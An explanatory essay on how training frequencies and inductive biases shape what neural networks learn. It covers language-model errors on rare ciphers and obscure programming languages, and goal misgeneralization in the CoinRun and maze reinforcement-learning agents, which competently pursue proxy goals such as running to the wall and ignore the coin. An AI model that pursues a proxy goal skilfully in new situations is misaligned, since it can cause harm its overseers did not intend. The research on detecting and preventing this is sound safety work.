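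On average, the penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, so the network has to learn how common each kind of task is. Suppose a high cue value means "yes" in 90% of the training tasks and "no" in the other 10%, and one example in five is mislabeled. If a new task begins with an example that fits the reversed rule, that example is four times as likely under the reversed rule (80%) as under the usual one (20%). But the odds started at 9 to 1 for the usual rule, so they still favor it by 9 to 4. After a second such example, they favor the reversed rule by 16 to 9. A network trained on equal numbers of both kinds of task would have favored the reversed rule after the first example.

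A learned prior of this kind is a soft bias. In a world where most tasks follow the reversed rule, the network learns the rule more slowly, but a few examples correct it. A rule that never appeared in training is a harder case because the best strategy for the training tasks assigns it zero probability. Training therefore does not determine how the network will handle it.

### People and networks trained on realistic tasks

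In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used meta-learning to test whether people's biases match the problems of everyday life. Nobody can count how often each kind of problem comes up in daily life, so they used a language model to generate problems instead. They asked Claude-v2 to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to produce 20 pairs of values for each. This gave about 10,000 tasks of predicting one quantity from another. They also made about as many tasks of sorting things into two categories, and three sets of about 7,000 tasks of choosing between two options.

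About 75% of the relationships in the first group were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear ones sloped upward. Jagadish and colleagues compared these tasks with 60 real datasets, and the category tasks with another 28, and found similar statistics. They then meta-trained networks on each kind of task, a method they call Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI), and compared the networks with people in 15 experiments.

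Like people, the networks learned rising lines more accurately than falling ones and predicted values that were too low when a line continued beyond the examples. The table compares them with rival models. In the first three rows, the rival is a network that Jagadish and colleagues meta-trained on tasks drawn from a hand-made prior. The other rows give the estimated share of participants whose choices each model explained best.

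| Human task | Measure | ERMI | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a curve through plotted points | Squared error | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Drawing a curve beyond the points | Squared error | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Learning six kinds of category | Squared error | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| The same six kinds, choice by choice | Share of people | 43% | 41% (a Bayesian model of categorization) |
| Learning a nonlinear category rule | Share of people | 32% | 24% (generalized context model) |
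| Choosing between options with two cues | Share of people | 73% | 27% (four rivals together) |
| Choosing between options with four cues | Share of people | 63% | 37% (four rivals together) |

The choice tasks bear on two heuristics, take-the-best and tallying. Claude-v2 generated three sets of tasks. It was instructed to list the cues in order of importance in the first set and to make every cue point in a known direction in the second, and it had neither instruction for the third. The network trained on the first set came to rely mostly on one cue, as in take-the-best. The second network weighted the cues almost equally, as in tallying, and the third used a weighted combination. People do the same when they know the order, the directions or neither. Nobody had programmed either heuristic into the networks, which fits the view of Parpart and colleagues that heuristics act as strong priors.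 But networks with hand-made priors developed the same three strategies, so this result doesn't depend on the tasks being realistic.

Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adaptation to realistic tasks is enough to explain much of human learning and decision making. The evidence is good for function learning and decision making but weaker for category learning, where a lead of 43% to 41% with standard errors of 5 points is a tie. The tasks may also partly reflect psychology textbooks, because the published prompts open by telling Claude-v2 that a psychologist wants to run a function learning experiment. Language models that predicted people's answers directly did worse than ERMI, so the advantage came from the specialized networks and their training tasks.

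### Reusing past computation

A meta-trained network answers a new question using weights learned from earlier tasks. Ishita Dasgupta calls this reuse of past computation amortized inference. In *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta explains that a reasoner without memory calculates probabilities from scratch for each query, while an amortizing one fits one set of parameters for all queries. Those parameters give good answers on average over the queries it has met, so it handles frequent queries better than rare ones and errs when a query is unlike past ones.

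Suppose a reasoner has too little capacity to tell two queries apart, so it must give both the same answer. The right answer is 0.2 for the query that makes up 90% of its experience and 0.8 for the query that makes up the other 10%. The answer with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is off by 0.06 on the common query and 0.54 on the rare one.

Psychologists had long disagreed about whether people give too little weight to prior probabilities or to new evidence. Dasgupta showed that the same human-like model can make either mistake, depending on the queries it has seen before. In an experiment, she also changed people's responses by changing the queries they saw earlier. She found a similar dependence on past data in a system that represents the meaning of sentences. It used crude rules that happened to work because of regularities in how researchers had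 built its training data. When she added training sentences that broke these regularities, the system learned more systematic rules.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which tasks lose when a network has limited room. In their simplified model, each task consists of features, and the usefulness of feature j for task k is

uₖⱼ = πₖλₖⱼ

Here πₖ is the task's share of the training examples and λₖⱼ is how much of the task the feature explains. A network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones. Suppose one task makes up 95% of training and another 5%, and each task has four features that explain amounts in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the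 rare task, however long it trains, even though the rare task's best feature explains 16 times as much of its task as the common task's fourth feature explains of its own.

Larger networks have spare capacity, and they also retain what they learn about a rare task until it next appears. In smaller networks, updates from common tasks erase that learning before the rare task reappears. Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text with invented tasks inserted at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Models should therefore have less trouble with rare tasks as they grow.

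### Predicting a model's errors from its training

If training frequencies shape a model in this way, someone who knows its training text should be able to predict its errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made such predictions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. They expected the models to do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally complex rare ones. They also expected the models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is.

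The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the first factor on the right would be enough to identify it if the model understood the cipher perfectly. Because the model's grasp is imperfect, several decodings may seem possible. If the correct but unusual word fits the letters 10 times as well as a wrong word that is 100 times as common, the product is 10 times as large for the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the model carries it out.

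McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. People in online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide hints and plot details, so it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. To vary the probability of the answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some words for unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

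| Task | Favourable condition | Accuracy | Unfavourable condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Decoding rot-13 | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

GPT-4 also correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

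The errors were often fluent English. One message, enciphered with a shift of 12, began "Well, it was not exactly planned", and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Only the lengths of the first four words match. Enciphered messages on the internet nearly always decode into ordinary sentences, so writing a likely sentence with the right word lengths usually gives the same result as applying the shift. The two methods give different results on the shuffled sentences.

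Comparing rot-13 with other shifts is an imperfect test of task frequency. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting 13 places forward gives the same result as shifting 13 places back, so a model that confuses the two directions still decodes rot-13 correctly but fails on every other shift. The other pairs of tasks avoid this problem, as do the comparisons between likely and unlikely answers, which use the same cipher for both. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect of answer probability holds across a range of models and tasks.

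### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to work through problems step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on it. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of task frequency was much smaller. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, but it scored so high on some of them that a difference would have been hard to detect. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder, and o1 then did better on the common versions. When all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. When the sentences to be decoded were unlikely ones, it did better with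 text shifted by 13 letters than with text shifted by 12. A rare version could also take far more tokens even when accuracy barely changed, as when o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) instead of the first (100%).

Results are similar for Atbash, a cipher that replaces A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini handled Atbash much better than the company's GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had none, did better still, so reasoning training was not the only way to improve.

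### Where learned expectations still show in 2026

By Bayes' rule, a prior matters most when the evidence is weak, and some results from 2026 fit this. The word "may" more often expresses possibility than permission, while "must" more often expresses obligation than inference. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences followed these frequencies only when the context left the meaning unclear. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave a model text in an unknown cipher and asked it to guess the underlying language. It consistently answered English when the original text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

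*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes measuring such a prior by giving a model random letters and asking which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts produced them. Random letters give no evidence for one shift over another, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

Rare words can also lower accuracy on some grammatical constructions. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models' grammar judgements on the same constructions with common and rare words. On one type of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. On causative sentences, accuracy dropped 9 points under one scoring method but did not drop under another. *FreqBLiMP* cautions against attributing the drops entirely to a loss of grammatical knowledge, because rare words can also make a construction itself less familiar.

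In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models the same 80 problems in familiar programming languages and in five obscure ones. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any obscure language. Adding three solved examples to the request raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

Rarity is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra consider this design a more important cause than the shortage of training text. The scores also do not rise with the amount of public code, since the models did best in Befunge-98, which has less of it than Brainfuck or Whitespace.

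Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got a very different result in a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, which let models edit files, run code any number of times and submit each solution up to three times. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in both studies.

| Language | Public projects tagged on GitHub | One attempt from documentation | Up to five rounds with error messages | With full tools |
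|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate code in the obscure languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 instead of writing it directly, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did about as well using JavaScript or Rust as Python, so it needed a familiar language, but not Python specifically.

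Weaker models gained little from a written description of the strategy. With ready-made Python helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4. A model therefore needs more than familiarity with Python, because it also has to use Python to build a working method.

### New problems in a familiar language

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training text. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Scientific American reported that the problems were new and unlike those in training, and that the best of several early models solved fewer than 2% of them. The magazine took this as a sign that the models could not reason. The top score reached 40.7% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and 94%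 by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that no training text could have contained the solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits all 372 papers in OpenAI's October release with "clever new ideas". These results refute the idea that a language model can only repeat or lightly rearrange what it has read.

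McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but stated that they were not calling any of them impossible. FrontierMath cannot test their claim, because a test needs two versions of a task that are equally difficult but differ in how often they appear in training text. A new theorem may also be less foreign to a model than a Brainfuck program, because its notation, definitions and many of the methods for proving it are common in that text.

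Familiarity can still inflate a model's score on supposedly new problems. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. On fresh puzzles of the same genre, it only tied two rival models. In one game, it stated the hidden rules before its first move.

The evidence suggests that training frequencies influence which tasks a model finds easy, especially when it answers directly and has little evidence, but they do not set a fixed limit on what it can do. Text frequency has also become a poorer guide to what a model was trained on, because developers now add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A task that is rare on the internet may be common in this later training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an analysis has to consider every kind of training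 a system has received.

They also suggested letting models run Python code. For a shift cipher, this would remove the effect of unlikely answers, because a correct program moves each letter by the same amount whatever the sentence. The model would still have to recognize that the task calls for a program.

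## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, and training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. In a new environment, the network can act as skilfully as before but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, the best known in a video game called CoinRun.

### Training with the coin at the wall

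The CoinRun agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

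The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end. This happened with every random seed the researchers tried.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running right often touches a coin in its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by a different method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation and collected 65.42% of coins overall.

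The coin may still have influenced the agents slightly. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often.

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, or 2%. The agents then went for the moved coin far more often, and randomizing a larger share of the levels helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the failure.

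### Two proxies in one agent

The training method in these experiments has two parts, an actor and a critic, which share an image-processing network. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current scene, and training strengthens actions that turn out better than that estimate.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall there.

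If the actor, like the critic, had learned to get to the wall, it would have stopped there. The researchers tested this with levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "get to the wall". Both had learned from the same levels and rewards, so Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of the actor and critic. An actor could therefore pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the intended goal.

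### Following a misleading guide

The CoinRun experiment was designed to show the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose in an existing system. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. Its input included its past rewards. During training, a second player, controlled by a program, often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

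At test time, the agent met a player that always chose a wrong order. It kept following that player and losing reward, although its input contained evidence of its mistakes. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This capability failure did less damage, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues likewise produced a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the image.

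Langosco and colleagues also checked that their definition, which compares how well an agent and a device each explain a path, separates the two kinds of failure. They constructed paths through a simple grid and calculated how improbable each path was under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Improbability if an agent produced it | Improbability if a device produced it |
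|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The numbers are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a gap of 16 is a very large difference in probability. Only the wandering path looks more like the work of a device. However, the researchers built these paths by hand and concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

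### Why skill can survive when the goal does not

In any varied training, a wrong belief about the world lowers reward because the agent eventually acts on it and fails, but a wrong goal doesn't lower reward as long as it calls for the same actions as the intended one. Suppose one CoinRun agent misjudges wide gaps and dies in one level in ten, while another jumps perfectly but runs for the wall. Suppose also that when the coin is moved, the second agent touches it by accident in half of the levels.

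| Agent | Average reward, coin at the wall | Average reward, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps well, seeks the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Misjudges gaps, seeks the coin | 9 | 9 |
| Jumps well, runs for the wall | 10 | 5 |

Training can raise the second agent's reward by correcting its jumps, but it can't raise the third agent's reward by changing its goal. If 2% of the training levels had a moved coin, running for the wall would lower the average reward by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per level. That loss is small, but training could reduce it by making the agent go for the coin.

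Skill also carries over because much of it serves either goal. An agent needs to know how far a jump will carry it whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind about regret, which is how much less reward an agent expects to earn than it would with the best possible strategy. If an agent keeps its regret low under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment, its decisions contain an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. The model is exact if the regret is zero.

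The proof works by gradually changing the environment and noting where the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor gives a drug whenever infection is more likely than not, and an observer wants to know how likely the doctor thinks infection is. The observer tells the doctor that an earlier treatment cured a random share r of the infected patients. If the doctor stops giving the drug once r passes 37.5%, the doctor's estimate of the remaining probability of infection at that point must be one half, so the original estimate was 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. With enough such questions, the observer can reconstruct the whole causal model, including variables that the doctor never sees directly.

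Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any goal that depends on the model's variables. A model of the environment thus makes an agent competent but doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply directly to CoinRun. It covers tasks in which the decision leaves the environment unchanged, such as diagnosis, but each jump in CoinRun changes what happens next. They expected the result to extend to tasks where actions have such effects, and Ceriscioli and Mohan published an extension in 2025. The theorem also assumes an agent that copes with a very wide range of changes, but altered contrast alone made the CoinRun agent fail. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect accurate models in very robust agents, but not evidence that the CoinRun agent had one.

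### Goal-environment ambiguity

Richens and Everitt took the agent's goal as given. They are also among the authors of a later paper that drops this assumption. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions under which training takes place, U the goal that training rewards and Ũ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between the two if

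for every condition σ in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies,

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. With the coin always at the wall, CoinRun is ambiguous in this sense between reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

Friedl and colleagues then prove that ambiguity makes goal misgeneralization possible. They assume that the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally throughout S, and that under some condition outside S, every policy that is best for Ũ scores very badly on U. The method may then produce an agent that pursues Ũ under that condition.

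The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. That depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting what an agent will do elsewhere from how it was trained. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

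Moving the coin in even a tiny share of levels removes the ambiguity entirely, but the effect on training is gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in mazes that ordinary training can still produce the proxy goal if well below 2% of levels distinguish it from the intended goal.

The contests between take-the-best and regression did not raise this problem, because the researchers had fixed the criterion in advance. If the task is to judge which city is larger, a method's error is its distance from the true answer. The CoinRun agent's performance depends on which goal it is scored on. It does badly at collecting moved coins and well at reaching the end of the level. Greater skill reduces a forecaster's error, but it mainly helps this agent reach the wrong place more reliably. Langosco and colleagues therefore consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a capability failure,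 which causes accidents, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Human tastes from an earlier environment

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans. Evolution selected for genes that led to more descendants, but people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Rational Animations, which makes educational videos, gives the example of a craving for sweet and fatty food. The craving helped early humans survive when such food was scarce, and it persists now that food is plentiful and it can do harm. Similarly, contraception has separated sex from reproduction. People have kept their skills in the modern environment and use them to get what they like.

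The comparison also suggests why proxies are easy to learn. A taste for sugar gives feedback at every meal, while the number of a person's descendants becomes clear only after decades. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Singh and others, which found that a learner with limited experience often does better on the true goal when trained on a proxy.

Researchers in ecological rationality describe a related pattern. *Rethinking Cognitive Biases* uses the term "adaptive mismatch" for ways of thinking that suited their original environment but do poorly in a new one. It attributes them to cultural learning rather than treating them as fixed products of evolution. Such a mismatch is closer to a capability failure, because the person may still want the right thing.

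Critics object that evolution and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, differ too much for one to be evidence about the other. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights, and repeats this many thousands of times. Evolution selects among genomes and cannot adjust a brain's connections this way. People then acquire many of their goals by learning during their lives. On this view, a person living today is comparable to a new model that learned in the modern environment, rather than an old model moved into it.

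But the analogy requires only that both processes select by results, whatever produced those results, and do so in a limited range of environments. Both do. The point about learning is also weaker for tastes than for other goals, since newborn babies already prefer sweet things. Gradient descent trained the CoinRun agents, so nobody now needs the analogy to show that such failures can happen. The objection does succeed against using human history to estimate how often they will happen in AI systems.

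### Is inductive bias only a tie-breaker?

Researchers who studied a maze-solving network reject the idea, suggested by the definition of ambiguity, that training first selects the goals that earn the most reward and inductive bias then breaks the tie among them. The network controls a mouse that earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

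If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, it is in the top-right corner in only one level in 25. A mouse that always stops in the corner misses most of its reward, so going to the corner does not tie with going to the cheese. If reward came first and bias only broke ties, the trained mouse should always have gone to the cheese. In tests with the cheese elsewhere, it did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. The researchers conclude that the network had learned several partial tendencies, which they call shards, each stronger in certain situations, such as when the mouse is near the cheese.

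Others reply that hardly anyone holds the strict tie-breaker view, since it would imply that networks simply memorize their training data. They may be right, but the objection still corrects an easy misreading of the definitions. Langosco and colleagues were surprised to find that maze agents kept using location as a proxy even when the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area. Image classifiers have also relied on a simple cue that was right 95% of the time while ignoring more complex cues that were always right. In both cases, the bias outweighed a difference in reward or accuracy.

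The tie-breaker picture fits CoinRun better, because the two goals are exactly tied when the coin is always at the wall. Even there, the actor and the critic learned different proxies, and the coin may still have influenced the agent slightly, so there may be no single answer to which goal the agent learned. Describing what the agent tends to do in each kind of situation can be more accurate, but it is harder to use for predicting what the agent will do in a new one.

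### Noticing the shift and asking for help

An agent could avoid the consequences of a wrong goal if it noticed that something had changed and asked for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and could let the expert choose its next action. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask, with the number of requests held equal.

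Five of the methods used the agent's confidence in its next action. Under one, the agent asked for help whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold taken from training. All five did better than no help, but the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and seldom when it came across the coin. This is to be expected, because low confidence can show that an agent has no clear next move, but an agent with a wrong goal still has one as it runs past the coin.

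Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns what normal input looks like and scores how far new input differs from that. It barely beat the confidence scores when applied to the game's pictures, perhaps because a coin takes up few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes from each picture. But asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence scores, probably because random requests often came before the agent had passed the coin.

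To see how much better asking for help could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the moved-coin levels, which developers usually cannot do. Both far outperformed the other methods, but they asked at different times.

| Input to the network that decides when to ask | Requests with the coin in view | Requests with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the game | 11.4% | 0% |
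| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The network that received internal features requested the expert's help mainly near ledges, where the expert's choice of jump often led to a coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a network that does well by detecting ledges gains little from also detecting a faint trace of the coin. But the inference is plausible, since training never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall. If the inference is right, no detector that relies on those features could detect that the coin had moved.

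*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. However, the CoinRun test levels in this study differ from the training levels in difficulty, not in the position of the coin, so the results apply more to agents that lack skill than to agents with a wrong goal.

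Benjamin Plaut, who worked on both studies, reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the elaborate detectors did worse in CoinRun and a maze task than the simple heuristic of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it. Like take-the-best, this rule relies on a single cue, and the cue suits the environment. A CoinRun level continues until the agent touches the coin, dies or runs out of time, so a long attempt is a sign that the agent has missed the coin. The rule would help little in a task that appears finished once the agent reaches the proxy goal. The agent also asks for help only after making the mistake, which is harmless in a game but could be too late for a surgical robot.

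Some researchers expect more capable systems to solve the problem themselves. A system able to do science should notice that "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit its past rewards, and it could then try both or ask a person. But it would have to treat its goal as an open question. A system committed to one goal might notice the ambiguity but have no reason to resolve it.

Shah and colleagues suggest building in the uncertainty by training several networks that all fit the data and deferring to people when the networks disagree. They warn that the system may defer too often if it acts only on unanimous decisions. It may also defer too rarely. CoinRun agents with different random seeds all ran past the coin, so a group of them would probably agree on the wrong action and never defer.

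## Maze agents and the share of training levels that expose a proxy goal

CoinRun agents largely stopped running past the coin once 2% of their training levels placed it away from the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what happens when such levels are rarer, and whether a training method can compensate by selecting for them. Their main example is a new version of the mouse-and-cheese maze. In nearly every training level the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

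### A proxy that is good enough in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues grade distinguishing levels by how much reward a policy can lose by pursuing the proxy there. Let V(π; θ) be the return of policy π in level θ, which is the average total reward it collects, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best possible return by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because a mouse may have several equally short routes to the corner, one of which passes through the cheese.

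In these mazes, the value of the cheese falls with the time the mouse takes to reach it, from 1 at the first step to about 0.88 at the 128th, when the attempt ends. A mouse that misses cheese it could have reached therefore loses at least 0.88, so 0.8 is a realistic value for C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift raises the share of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. In both, all other levels are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

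Training seldom finds the very best policy, so the analysis assumes that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Theorem 1 then says:

if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that is acceptable in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best return there by more than βC.

Suppose α and ε are both 1%, C is 0.8 and β is 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99% of the training levels. It can lose at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment every level is distinguishing, and the policy can lose more than 0.8 on average. If only half of the deployment levels were distinguishing, the average loss could still exceed 0.4.

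Like the proof by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Policies that go to the cheese are also within the tolerance, and the theorem does not model the inductive biases that determine which kind of policy training produces. It also does not identify a safe share of distinguishing levels. If a policy that always pursues the proxy loses 0.9 in each of these levels, it stays within a tolerance of 1% until their share passes 1.1%.

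### Regret and the choice of levels

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study replaces average return with regret, which they calculate level by level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Three imaginary mice show the difference this makes when the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels.

| Mouse | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Highest regret in any level |
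|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese with small detours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

The mouse that ignores the cheese has by far the highest maximum regret, yet training on the average slightly favours it over the mouse that makes detours.

Minimax expected regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose expected regret is lowest under the mix of levels that is worst for it. If Λ stands for a mix of levels, the rule picks the policy π that achieves

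min over π of ( max over Λ of G(π; Λ) )

To approximate this in training, researchers add a second program, called the adversary, which selects levels where the agent's regret is high. They don't have to specify the proxy goal for this to work. The agent trains on the selected levels, and the adversary then selects again. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more and more of these levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

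Theorem 2 says that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls short of the best return in deployment by at most ε, whatever the values of α and β. The proof takes two steps:

1. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its regret under the worst mix.
2. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

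With a tolerance of 1%, the loss in deployment is thus at most 0.01, compared with more than 0.8 in the example for Theorem 1. If the adversary finds only a mix within η of the worst one, the bound loosens to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

An adversary that looked only for low returns would not work, because it would favor mazes that teach the agent nothing. In some randomly generated mazes, walls cut the cheese off completely, so every policy scores 0. These mazes have the lowest return, but their regret is also 0 because no policy could do better. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proved a more general result. If success and failure are far enough apart in score, and some policy succeeds wherever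 success is possible, then minimax regret picks a policy that does so. Maximizing average or worst-case return can fail to pick such a policy.

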